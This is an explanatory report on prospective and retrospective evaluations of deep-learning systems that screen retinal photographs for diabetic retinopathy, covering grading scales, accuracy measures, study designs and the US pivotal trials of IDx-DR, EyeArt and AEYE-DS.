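# Prospective clinical evaluation of deep-learning screening for diabetic retinopathy

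## Diabetic retinopathy screening and how an automated screener is judged

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage caused by diabetes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. About 30 percent of people with diabetes have it, according to a 2026 review in the trade journal *Retinal Physician*, and it remains a leading cause of preventable blindness among working-age adults. Treatment works best before vision is impaired. Health services therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes who have no visual symptoms, and refer those with signs of serious disease to an eye specialist.

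Over the past decade, developers have built deep-learning systems to read these photographs. These programs learn to recognize patterns from large numbers of labelled examples. The early tests used stored images. Researchers then evaluated the systems prospectively, meaning they tested them in clinics on patients as they arrived.

### The disease and its grades

High blood sugar blocks some of the small vessels that feed the retina, causing them to leak fluid or bleed. The eye compensates by growing new vessels, but these work badly and bleed easily (National Eye Institute, *Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2025). Blood can then spill into the gel that fills the eye, and scars can pull the retina away from the back of the eye. At that stage a person may suddenly lose sight.

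Leaking fluid can also collect in the macula, the central part of the retina used to see fine detail, and make it swell. This swelling is called diabetic macular edema (DME). It can occur at any grade of DR, so graders record it separately.

Early DR rarely causes symptoms because the first lesions are tiny and most do not affect central vision. *Mapping disparities in diabetic eye exam adherence using geographic information systems* (2026) cites an analysis of US survey data from 2005–2008, which found that 73 percent of people with DR did not know they had it.

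Most screening studies use the international severity scale or the finer research scale of the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), a US trial that reported in 1991. The table compares the two scales. Its last column comes from a worked example in WHO's *Diabetic retinopathy screening* (2020), a guide for European health ministries. The example does not count DME.

| Grade of DR | What the retina shows | ETDRS level | People per 1,000 screened |
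|---|---|---|---|
| None | No abnormality | 10 | 760 |
| Mild | Microaneurysms (tiny bulges in vessel walls) only | 20 | 150 |
| Moderate | Also small hemorrhages, fatty deposits called hard exudates, or pale "cotton wool" spots | 35–47 | 60 |
| Severe | Many hemorrhages in all four quadrants, beaded veins in two, or abnormal small vessels in one | 53 | 20 |
| Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding into the gel or just in front of the retina | Above 53 | 10 |

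A screening program has to set a threshold on this scale, and the studies use three. Referable DR usually means moderate DR or worse, or DME. The American Diabetes Association advises prompt referral to an ophthalmologist at the same threshold in *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026). More-than-mild DR (mtmDR), the target in the US trials, means ETDRS level 35 or higher, or DME, in at least one eye. In practice it identifies much the same patients as referable DR. Vision-threatening DR is narrower and means severe or proliferative disease, or DME.

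Definitions of disease severity vary. WHO's glossary, for instance, counts macular edema as sight-threatening only when it involves the center of the macula. England's scale has three grades of disease, while the international scale has four (Cleland, 2023, *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*). A system's accuracy therefore depends on the definition used. Chia, Hersch and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, scored one system separately on more-than-mild, vision-threatening and all-cause referable disease.

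The referral threshold strongly affects how many patients specialist clinics receive. In the worked example above, setting it at moderate DR sends 90 of every 1,000 people to a specialist. Lowering it to mild DR raises that number to 240. Raising it to severe DR cuts referrals to 30, but 60 people with moderate disease then wait until their next screening.

### Why yearly screening, and who misses it

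Screening has to follow a schedule because there are no symptoms to prompt a visit. The American Diabetes Association recommends a first eye examination at diagnosis for people with type 2 diabetes, who may have had high blood sugar for years without knowing it, and five years after onset for adults with type 1. Examinations are then yearly, but the interval can be extended to two years for people with clear results and well-controlled blood sugar. England now invites people every two years once two tests in a row have found no DR, according to the NHS overview *Diabetic eye screening* (2026).

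The benefit of catching the disease in time is well established. In the Diabetic Retinopathy Study, a large early trial of laser treatment for proliferative disease, severe vision loss occurred in 15.9 percent of untreated eyes and 6.4 percent of treated ones. Drugs injected into the eye are now the first choice for most DME that impairs sight.

Many people still miss the examination. In 2023, 66.0 percent of adults with diagnosed diabetes had seen an eye doctor in the past year, compared with 64.8 percent in 2019, according to *Increase the proportion of adults with diabetes who have a yearly eye exam*, from the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP). The share who had their retinas properly examined is probably lower. According to ODPHP's notes on method, the survey question has covered any eye exam by an eye doctor since 2019, whereas the earlier question covered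 an exam with dilated pupils.

England, unlike the United States, has a national program that keeps a list of people with diabetes and invites them for screening. It reached 83 percent of those eligible in 2018/2019. By 2009–2010, DR was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults in England, for the first time in at least five decades. WHO regards this as compelling evidence for systematic screening with timely treatment, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and diabetes care may have improved for other reasons over the same years.

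In poorer countries, the obstacle to screening is often a shortage of specialists. About 80 percent of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries, while most of the world's ophthalmologists practice in rich ones. This shortage and the need for a second appointment at an eye clinic are the main reasons to put a camera and an automatic reader where people already go for diabetes care.

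### A screening visit

A 59-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and no eye complaints might be screened during a routine appointment at her family doctor's office. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a procedure for this in ten US primary care practices. A staff member with four hours of training would seat her at a fundus camera, which photographs the back of the eye in color, and take two pictures of each eye. One is centered on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.

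Software then checks, within seconds, whether the four pictures cover the right area and have adequate focus, color and exposure. If they fail, the operator retakes them. After three failed attempts the woman gets drops to widen her pupils, and the operator has three more tries. About three quarters of the people in the study needed no drops. Cataracts are a common reason for failure, because a clouded lens blocks the camera's view. If the pictures still fail, the software returns "insufficient quality" and she needs to be examined another way. Otherwise it returns either "mtmDR detected" or "mtmDR not detected". In routine use, she is referred to an eye specialist if mtmDR is detected and returns in a year if it is not.

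In England the visit is different. A screener tests her sight on a letter chart, routinely puts drops in both eyes, takes the photographs and warns her not to drive afterwards. The visit takes about half an hour, and she goes home without a result. Trained graders read the images later. NHS England's *Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements* (2025) provides for primary, secondary and arbitration grading, and a clinical lead or senior grader must confirm the outcome when the graders find referable disease. Letters then go to her and her doctor, with a referral to the hospital eye service if she needs one. If the graders cannot grade the photographs, an examiner can look at her retina directly through a slit lamp, a type of microscope.

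In the US office, screening software is autonomous, meaning that staff act on its result without a clinician reading the image. In a program like England's, it can do the first reading and leave any later readings to people. An English evaluation described in *Retinal Physician* modelled this triage by sending every case the software flagged to human graders, who also checked a random 10 percent of the cases it cleared. Scotland has used an earlier generation of grading software since 2012 to clear the roughly 40 percent of patients at lowest risk, and human graders read the rest.

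Under triage, a false alarm takes a grader a few minutes to review, while under autonomous use it sends the patient to a specialist. A missed case is dangerous in both arrangements, because usually nobody looks at the photograph again until the next screening.

### From photograph to decision

Most of these systems use a convolutional neural network. The computer reads a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the color of each pixel. The network slides small filters, which are patches of adjustable weights, across the grid. At every position it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so one filter may yield high values at dark round dots and another at bright yellow edges. The next layer of filters works on these results, and after many layers the numbers correspond to larger patterns, such as a cluster of hemorrhages. The last step combines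 the numbers into one score, usually between 0 and 1. During training, the computer compares its score for each of many thousands of photographs with a human grader's label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

Abràmoff and colleagues built a screener with separate detectors for microaneurysms, hemorrhages and exudates. They trained the detectors, most of which were convolutional networks, on more than a million small patches of retinal images. A second algorithm combined the detectors' outputs into a single result for the patient. Other developers train one network on whole photographs without specifying which features it should detect.

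To turn the system's score into a decision, the developer picks an operating point, a cut-off above which the system calls the case positive. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but also refers more healthy people. A cut-off picked after seeing the test results will look better on those results than it would on new patients. In the US trial, an outside company locked the system, including its cut-off, before the first patient enrolled.

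### Measuring accuracy

The raw counts from that trial show how the usual measures work. In the trial, 819 people had both a software result and an independent diagnosis.

| | mtmDR present | mtmDR absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software: not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, here 173 of 198 (87.4 percent). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears, here 556 of 621 (89.5 percent). The paper's headline figures, 87.2 and 90.7 percent, come from a statistical model that also adjusts specificity for the way the trial recruited. The other two measures start from the result, since a patient or doctor knows the result but not whether the disease is present. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results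 that are correct, here 173 of 238 (72.7 percent). Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, here 556 of 581 (95.7 percent). PPV falls as the disease gets rarer, and this trial deliberately recruited extra people at high risk.

Any accuracy figure for a screening system depends on how the researchers counted ungradable images. The table leaves out 33 people whose photographs the software rejected, ten of whom had mtmDR. Counting those ten as missed would lower sensitivity to 83.2 percent. Counting them as caught, on the assumption that a rejected photograph leads to a referral, would raise it to 88.0 percent.

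Two measures summarize a system's performance across cut-offs. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and some researchers choose the cut-off that maximizes it. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images*, a study of photographs from 20 sites in India, used this method and reported 93.9 percent sensitivity and 96.0 percent specificity. The index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so a screening program that puts more weight on avoiding missed disease might well choose a lower cut-off.

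All of these measures assume that we know who has the disease. This knowledge comes from an independent diagnosis, called the reference standard, which varies in quality. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a panel of retinal specialists settled the grade of each photograph. Comparing a screener with this kind of standard can reveal misread photographs but not disease that the photographs do not show.

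Diabetic macular edema (DME) is the main concern because it is a thickening of the retina, which an ordinary flat photograph doesn't show directly. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI Grading* notes that graders have to infer it from hard exudates near the center of the macula. Abràmoff and colleagues used a more demanding standard. Certified photographers took wide-field stereoscopic pictures, three expert readers graded them by majority vote, and a separate optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan measured the thickness of the retina in cross-section. The scans found edema at the center of the macula in 19 people, and the readers had identified only six of them from the stereoscopic photographs.

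### What each kind of study can answer

A retrospective study runs the software on images collected earlier for another purpose. It can test cheaply whether the software's grades match the reference standard, using enough images to include many rare, severe cases. The Thai study with the specialist panel used 25,326 images from a national screening program, but all of them were gradable, so it could not show how often the software would be unable to grade a photograph.

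In a silent run, the software processes images from current patients, but the people treating them do not see its output. The risk is small because nobody's care changes. A silent run tests whether the system works on data as a clinic produces them, including any differences in how files reach the model. Measuring accuracy still requires a reference standard, and routine care does not always produce a good one.

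In a prospective accuracy study, researchers fix the plan and the model before enrolling patients, then arrange a reference diagnosis for each patient. This tests more of the real procedure, because the clinic's own staff take the photographs and patients whose eyes are hard to photograph are still counted. No one at the clinic needs to be shown the results. In the US trial, the disease results went to a contract research company and the practice staff never saw them, although the operators responded to the software's prompts about image quality. The trial could therefore measure how often the software was right, but not whether a patient with a positive result would have gone to the specialist.

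Researchers can address that last question with a randomized trial, in which they assign patients by chance to automated screening or usual care and compare the two groups' outcomes. Ideally they would measure vision, but vision loss can take years to appear, and a trial large and long enough to detect a difference would be expensive. Trials can instead measure earlier steps, such as whether patients completed an eye examination or attended a follow-up appointment.

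## Tests on stored retinal photographs

The case for trying deep learning in clinics first rested on retrospective studies. Two early studies, from Google in 2016 and from Singapore in 2017, reported accuracy close to that of human experts. Larger tests on archived photographs from working screening programs later produced more mixed results, especially when researchers ran several commercial systems on the same photographs.

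### The results of 2016 and 2017

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 128,175 photographs from EyePACS, a US telescreening network, and from three eye hospitals in India. Fifty-four US ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded the photographs, giving each one three to seven grades. The team deliberately included extra abnormal photographs, so 28.1 percent of the training images showed referable disease. Accuracy stopped improving at about 60,000 training images.

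The researchers then tested the system on two other sets of photographs, neither enriched with abnormal cases. EyePACS-1 contained 9,963 photographs taken at US screening sites in 2015. Messidor-2, a public benchmark set, contained 1,748 from three French hospitals. Seven or eight ophthalmologists read each photograph, and their majority vote was the reference standard. The AUC was 0.991 on EyePACS-1 and 0.990 on Messidor-2.

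Gulshan and colleagues had fixed two operating points on the development images. The first, which matched the ophthalmologists' specificity of about 98 percent, gave 90.3 percent sensitivity and 98.1 percent specificity on EyePACS-1. The second, chosen for the high sensitivity that screening needs, gave 97.5 percent sensitivity and 93.4 percent specificity on EyePACS-1, and 96.1 and 93.9 percent on Messidor-2. An earlier automated system had achieved similar sensitivity on Messidor-2, but its specificity was only 59.4 percent, which would send two in five healthy people to a specialist. The gain in specificity made automated screening look practical.

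These figures exclude 1,158 EyePACS-1 photographs that the ophthalmologists judged not fully gradable. The researchers got results closer to what a clinic would see when they included these photographs and counted them as cases to refer. The AUC fell to 0.974, and specificity at the screening setting fell from 93.4 to 84.0 percent, while sensitivity barely changed.

In the Singapore study, Ting and colleagues tested a system within a national screening program. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, they used nearly 72,000 images from the program, plus ten multi-ethnic cohorts, and reported an AUC of 0.936 for referable DR in the program. They had trained the system on 76,370 photographs from the program's 2010–2013 screenings. Two senior non-medical graders had read each of these, and a retinal specialist settled their disagreements. For the test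 photographs, from 2014–2015, a single retinal specialist supplied the reference standard. The team chose the operating point on the training data to give 90 percent sensitivity, and counted ungradable eyes, about 1 percent of the total, as referable.

The system correctly identified 90.5 percent of eyes with referable disease and 91.6 percent of eyes without it. The program's own graders had almost the same sensitivity, 91.2 percent, but their specificity was 99.3 percent. Lower specificity leads to a larger share of false positives when disease is rare. Only 3.0 percent of the test set had referable disease, and at that rate about one in four of the system's positive results would be correct, compared with about four in five of the graders'. The system detected every case of severe or proliferative DR, while the graders detected 88.5 percent. The team suggested that existing programs use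 the software for triage.

In the ten outside cohorts, sensitivity stayed above 91 percent, but specificity ranged from 73.3 to 92.2 percent. The same cut-off therefore produced many more false alarms in some cohorts than in others. Differences in the reference standards may explain some of this spread, since the graders ranged from optometrists to retinal specialists.

### Archives from working programs

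In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Thai and Google researchers compared a newer Google system with the 13 people who read photographs for Thailand's national program, one in each health region. The software detected 97 percent of moderate or worse DR and the graders detected 74 percent, with specificity of 96 and 98 percent respectively. Individual graders' sensitivity ranged from 41 to 91 percent. Of 398 photographs showing proliferative DR, the graders would have failed to refer 56 and the software 18.

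The study's reference standard made both the software and the graders look more accurate than they were. Retinal specialists reviewed the photographs on which software and grader disagreed about referable disease, but only a small sample of those on which they agreed. For the rest, the study took the shared grade as correct, so any disease that both missed counted as a correct negative for both. When the researchers used the sample to estimate what full review would have shown, the software's sensitivity fell from near-perfect to 86 percent, still above the graders', which fell to 61 percent.

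In *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019) ran EyeArt, a commercial system, on stored photographs from 101,710 consecutive patient visits to 404 US primary care clinics in the EyePACS network. Most of the researchers worked for EyeArt's maker, Eyenuk. Sensitivity was 91.3 percent and specificity 91.1 percent. The software processed all the photographs in less than 45 hours.

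The archive held 5,446 visits with severe or proliferative DR, and EyeArt flagged all but 83 of them (98.5 percent). The US primary care trial had only 198 people with mtmDR of any severity. Most prospective studies cannot estimate sensitivity to severe disease this precisely, because they would have to enroll about 100,000 patients to find as many cases.

An outside expert reviewed the 83 misses and judged that only 16 had severe disease. The expert did not review the cases EyeArt caught, so the correction could only improve the system's score, and the original 98.5 percent is the safer figure. The reference standard was also weaker than Google's in 2016, because a single certified grader usually decided each case. When an expert regraded 192 visits, agreement with the original graders was substantial but far from complete.

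### Several systems on the same photographs

Separate studies cannot show which system is better, because they differ in their patients, cameras and definitions of disease. Running the systems on the same photographs removes those differences, and stored images make this easy.

Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, tested seven systems from five companies on 311,604 images of 23,724 veterans from US Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta. Every system had regulatory approval or was in clinical use somewhere, and one had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0 to 85.9 percent and specificity from 60.4 to 83.7 percent, measured against the VA's original grades.

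The VA refers patients with any DR, even a single microaneurysm, which makes the task harder than in the earlier studies. Because the VA's original grades contain errors, the researchers had three eye doctors independently regrade 735 visits, and a retinal specialist settled disagreements. Measured against the new grades, the VA's graders reached 82.2 percent sensitivity and 84.4 percent specificity. Two systems were more sensitive than the graders, at 92.7 percent, but less specific. Only one system matched the graders on both measures.

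The VA graders missed no moderate or worse disease in the gradable images, and three of the systems did about as well. The weakest system missed 25.6 percent of proliferative cases. That estimate comes from few patients, but the strict referral threshold cannot explain why the system missed such advanced disease. Lee and colleagues concluded that using such a system would put patients at serious risk.

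Although the researchers promised anonymity, only five of the 23 companies they approached took part. The study showed that the systems differ widely, but hospitals can't use it to choose which one to buy because it doesn't name them.

The most recent large comparison names the products it tested. In November 2025, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues reported in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* on eight systems that had processed the photographs from 201,438 screening visits in North East London in 2021 and 2022. None of the companies had used the images for training. The reference standard was the program's final human grade for the worse eye.

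In England, referable disease means any diabetic maculopathy (signs of disease in the macula) or DR at ETDRS level 43 or above. The US trials use a lower threshold, level 35. The table gives each system's sensitivity for referable disease, excluding visits that the human graders called ungradable. The last column shows the share of visits without referable disease that the system flagged.

| System | Sensitivity, all patients (%) | White (%) | Black (%) | South Asian (%) | False positives, all patients (%) |
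|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 69.5 |
| EyeArt | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 39.8 |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8 | 96.4 | 94.2 | 96.1 | 60.1 |
| OphtAI | 89.8 | 92.4 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 25.5 |
| DRISTi | 87.2 | 91.0 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 44.0 |
| Remidio | 87.0 | 87.8 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 19.1 |
| MONA | 84.2 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 13.5 |
| Retmarker | 83.7 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 82.8 | 24.6 |

Some of the spread reflects the choice of cut-off. NEC caught nearly all cases by flagging most patients, while MONA flagged few patients and missed more cases. But some systems were better than others. EyeArt outperformed Eyecheckup, and OphtAI outperformed DRISTi, by catching more disease with fewer false alarms.

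All eight systems detected the more dangerous grades well, with sensitivity of at least 96.7 percent for moderate-to-severe DR, as England defines it, and at least 95.8 percent for proliferative DR. They differed mainly on patients with mild DR and maculopathy, who made up 18,620 of the 24,479 referable visits. Human graders also disagree more about these milder cases.

The same patients account for most of the differences between ethnic groups. Retmarker, DRISTi and OphtAI were 5 to 7 percentage points less sensitive in Black patients than in White patients. For the more severe grades, each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than 2 points between groups. Rudnicka and colleagues therefore describe performance as equitable for medium-risk and high-risk disease. That is reasonable, but it does not cover the macular disease that accounted for three quarters of referable visits.

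False alarms also varied by ethnic group, but not in a consistent direction. EyeArt wrongly flagged 48.1 percent of Black patients' visits and 35.8 percent of White patients', while DRISTi wrongly flagged 37.8 percent and 54.4 percent, respectively. A single cause, such as darker pigment in the retina, would not explain both patterns. For some systems, age mattered more than ethnicity. MONA's sensitivity was 90.2 percent in patients under 30 and 76.2 percent in those aged 75 or over, probably because cataracts and small pupils spoil more photographs in older people.

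England requires its human graders to exceed 85 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. Remidio was the only system to meet both standards. Specificity matters less when the systems are used for triage, which would have removed between 26 and 77 percent of visits from the graders' queue. The UK National Screening Committee has been considering whether to add these systems to the English program. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) describes the committee's approach to such evidence.

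EyeArt's specificity was 91.1 percent in the company's study of US clinics but only 60.2 percent in London. The two studies used different software versions and different definitions of disease. England's mild grade includes ETDRS level 35, which US studies count as more than mild, and EyeArt flagged 84.5 percent of visits with mild retinopathy and no maculopathy. It also flagged 26.4 percent of visits with no retinopathy. A program that planned its staffing on the US figure would have had far too few graders.

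### What the archives leave out

Stored photographs reflect the routine of the clinic that took them, so testing software on them cannot show what would have happened if it had rejected a picture while the patient was still there for a retake. The VA study suggests that the clinic's routine has a large effect on how many visits produce gradable photographs. Atlanta dilated every patient's pupils, trained its technicians extensively and retook poor photographs, and 2.5 percent of its visits were ungradable. Seattle did not routinely dilate pupils, and 16.2 percent of its visits were ungradable. A live system that prompts retakes might do better than its score on stored images, while one used by inexperienced staff might do worse.

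The missing photographs are unlikely to be a random sample. In the EyeArt study, the software rejected the images from 910 visits as unreadable, and 342 of those patients (38 percent) had severe or proliferative DR, compared with about 5 percent across all visits. The study counted these rejections as referrals, so screening would not have missed those patients. But it had already excluded 5,291 visits for which the human graders had not recorded a usable diagnosis, largely because the images were poor. If severe disease was as common in those visits as in the 910, the study left out many of the patients who most needed screening.

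Similar losses affect the other archives. The Thai researchers excluded 15 percent of their photographs because the grader, the software or both found them ungradable. In London, MONA's sensitivity fell from 84.2 to 75.2 percent when visits that human graders called ungradable counted as cases it should have detected, so the system had cleared many patients whose eyes the graders could not assess. No archive includes people who were never photographed. The Thai study narrowed its sample further by requiring images from both 2015 and 2017, which favors patients who return for screening.

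Some researchers also deliberately change the mix of patients. Grzybowski and Brona (2021), in *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*, chose a non-representative sample that included all the patients with referable DR from a local program. Such enrichment gives a small study enough cases to measure sensitivity, but it inflates PPV. In the Singapore program, where 3.0 percent of the test set had referable disease, the system's PPV works out to about 25 percent. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 66 percent at the 15.4 percent prevalence of the ten outside cohorts.

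The reference standard is the hardest weakness to fix. All these studies based the diagnosis mainly on the same photographs that the software read, so they largely missed disease that the photographs did not show. In London the graders could also see each patient's visual acuity, but a second grader reviewed only 10 percent of the visits that the first had cleared of DR. Any disease that a system found in the other 90 percent would have counted as a false positive.

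Gulshan and colleagues, like the Thai and EyeArt researchers, inferred macular edema from hard exudates, so their figures measure how well software finds exudates rather than swelling. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Diagnosis of Retinal Diseases* reports that IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 96.8 percent on Messidor-2. Its sensitivity was 87.2 percent in the later US primary care trial, which may be partly because the trial used a stricter standard.

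## The trials that led to authorization in the United States

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), the screener that Abràmoff and colleagues had tested in primary care. It was the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to work without a clinician reading the image. The FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. *Retinal Physician* lists these three as the systems with FDA clearance.

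Each company ran a prospective trial before authorization. Unlike the archive studies, these trials tested the software on new photographs while the patients were still in the room, and they based the reference diagnosis on better images than the software received. They were also much smaller, so a few patients can noticeably change the results.

### How the IDx-DR trial worked

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care practices. None had a previous diagnosis of DR. The researchers excluded anyone with lasting vision loss, blurred vision, floaters or a history of retinal treatment. The results therefore apply only to people without symptoms.

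Existing practice staff took the photographs. They had to attest that they had never photographed eyes before, and they received four hours of training, with no more for the rest of the study. Each operator also had to document successful imaging of ten patients before the trial, according to FDA's summary of its decision, which is reproduced in *IDx-DR*, a page in the medical device database of the consultancy Innolitics.

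The software returned a result for 96.1 percent of people who had a reference diagnosis. Of the people who got a result, 64.7 percent needed only one set of pictures, 11.7 percent needed one or two retries, and 23.6 percent needed eye drops, after which most succeeded on the next try.

During the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take the stereoscopic photographs and OCT scans for the reference diagnosis. The photographs covered more than twice the area of retina that the software analyzes. The readers did not see the software's result. They worked at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has graded images for many large diabetes trials.

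The main sensitivity figure of 87.2 percent includes only disease that the readers found in the stereoscopic photographs. Sensitivity was 85.9 percent when the researchers added macular edema that only the OCT scans revealed. The software flagged 16 of the 19 people whose scans showed edema at the center of the macula. Other lesions in the same eyes, rather than the swelling itself, probably triggered most of these results.

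The 25 cases that the software missed were mostly at the mild end of the target range. It flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or higher, including all 16 people with proliferative DR. It also caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease, but with so few severe cases, the true sensitivity for vision-threatening disease could be as low as 86 percent.

### What the statistical test showed

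The paper's abstract reports that the system exceeded its prespecified endpoints of 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity. The formal test was easier to pass because it required only that the lower end of each 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, lie above 75 percent for sensitivity and 77.5 percent for specificity. The 85 and 82.5 percent figures were the alternative hypotheses, which the researchers used to plan the size of the trial. FDA's summary also calls them performance thresholds.

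Both of the system's point estimates were above these higher figures, but the interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 percent. The trial therefore gives good evidence that sensitivity is above 75 percent, and probably above 80, but does not establish that it is above 85. The system would have passed by detecting roughly 160 of the 198 cases, or 81 percent. The evidence for specificity is stronger, because its interval starts at 88.3 percent, above both figures.

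The software would miss about 180 of every 1,000 people with more-than-mild disease if its true sensitivity were at the bottom of the interval, and about 90 if it were at the top.

### Enrichment with high-risk patients

The plan called for 149 people with mtmDR and 682 without it. To find enough cases, the practices began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar partway through the trial, because they are more likely to have DR. The main criterion was a result above 9 percent on the HbA1c blood test, which reflects average sugar levels over recent months.

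Of the 819 people analyzed, 198 had mtmDR, which is 24.2 percent, although the published figure is 23.8. The share was 31.7 percent among the 319 people recruited through enrichment and 19.4 percent (97 people) among the other 500.

At the overall rate of disease, finding 149 cases takes about 620 people. If only 1 percent of patients had the disease, it would take 14,900, and few companies would pay for the dilated photographs that each of them would need from a certified photographer.

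The IDx-DR trial needed enrichment less than its planners expected. At a prevalence of 19.4 percent, recruiting the 682 people without mtmDR would also have brought in about 164 people with it, more than the plan required. But the researchers could not have known this because, by their account, nobody had measured DR to this standard in a primary care population. In the later AEYE-DS trial, which did not use enrichment, prevalence was only 12.3 percent. At that rate, finding 149 cases would require recruiting about 1,200 people.

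Enrichment can distort accuracy figures as well as prevalence. High-risk people without mtmDR are more likely to have mild DR, which software can easily mistake for mtmDR. The researchers therefore planned from the start to correct specificity for enrichment, which raised the estimate from 89.5 to 90.7 percent, but they planned no correction for sensitivity. If the extra cases were more severe than usual, they were also easier to detect, and the reported sensitivity would be somewhat too high. The researchers found no significant link between HbA1c and sensitivity, but 25 missed cases are too few to rule out a modest one.

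The trial's positive predictive value of 72.7 percent needs the most adjustment. With the adjusted sensitivity and specificity, it falls to about 69 percent at the prevalence among the 500 people recruited normally, and to about 57 percent at the prevalence in the AEYE-DS trial.

### Patients left out of the accuracy figures

The main accuracy figures for the IDx-DR trial exclude 73 of the 892 people who completed it. The reading center could not give a complete grade for 40 of them, and the software rejected the photographs of the other 33, ten of whom had mtmDR. How researchers count these people affects both sensitivity and specificity (see table).

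| Who counts, and how | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with both results | 87.4 | 89.5 |
| Rejected photographs count as referrals | 88.0 (183 of 208) | 86.3 (556 of 644) |
| Rejected photographs count as no referral | 83.2 (173 of 208) | 89.9 (579 of 644) |
| Worst case for missing reference grades | 80.7 | 89.8 |

Counting rejections as referrals most closely follows the product's instructions, which tell staff to retest these patients or refer them. By this count, the software misses no additional disease but sends another 23 people without mtmDR to a specialist. The 88.0 percent figure is realistic only if clinics follow the instructions, and it falls to 83.2 percent if they send these patients home without a referral.

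In the worst-case analysis, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software was wrong about all 40 people who lacked a reference grade. Sensitivity then fell to 80.7 percent, and the lower bound of its interval was 76.7 percent, just above the 75 percent needed to pass. The specificity of 89.8 percent must include the adjustment for enrichment, since the unadjusted figure was already lower before the researchers added any errors.

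Nearly half of the excluded participants had a clouded lens or a lens that could not be graded, compared with about a tenth of those analyzed. Black participants made up 46.6 percent of the excluded group and 28.2 percent of the analyzed group. The paper reports no significant difference by race between the groups, but a simple comparison of those shares gives a p-value of about 0.001. The finding that accuracy did not vary by race therefore applies only to people who got both a result and a reference grade.

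### The EyeArt and AEYE-DS trials

Ipp, Liljenquist and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection*, tested EyeArt in a trial that overlapped with IDx-DR's. AEYE-DS came later, and the fullest account of its trial is the summary for the FDA reproduced by Innolitics. Both trials used a reading center's grades of stereoscopic widefield photographs as the reference standard.

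| | IDx-DR | EyeArt | AEYE-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | January–July 2017 | April 2017–May 2018 | October 2020–November 2021 |
| Sites | 10 primary care practices | 15 primary care and eye care facilities | 8 hospitals, clinics and research centers |
| People enrolled | 900 | 942 | 531 |
| High-risk enrichment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Photographs per eye | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit of analysis | Person | Eye | Person |
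| Dilation needed | 23.6% of people | 12.6% of eyes | About 12% of people |
| Result obtained, with dilation if needed | 96.1% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Sensitivity for mtmDR (95% interval) | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) | 95.5% (92.4–98.5) | 93.0% (83.3–97.2) |
| Specificity for mtmDR (95% interval) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) | 85.0% (82.6–87.4) | 91.4% (88.2–93.7) |

EyeArt's sensitivity and specificity in the table are for photographs taken without dilation. Its sensitivity is higher than IDx-DR's and its specificity is lower, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Ipp and colleagues scored each eye separately, while the IDx-DR trial scored each patient. A patient with two healthy eyes avoids a referral only if the software clears both. A specificity of 85 percent per eye would therefore mean about 72 percent per patient if errors in the two eyes were unrelated, and 85 percent if they always occurred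 together. The true figure lies somewhere between, so a practice using EyeArt can expect more unnecessary referrals than the per-eye specificity suggests.

EyeArt also reports vision-threatening disease separately, with a sensitivity of 95.1 percent and a specificity of 89.0 percent. A clinic could use this result to refer the most urgent patients first.

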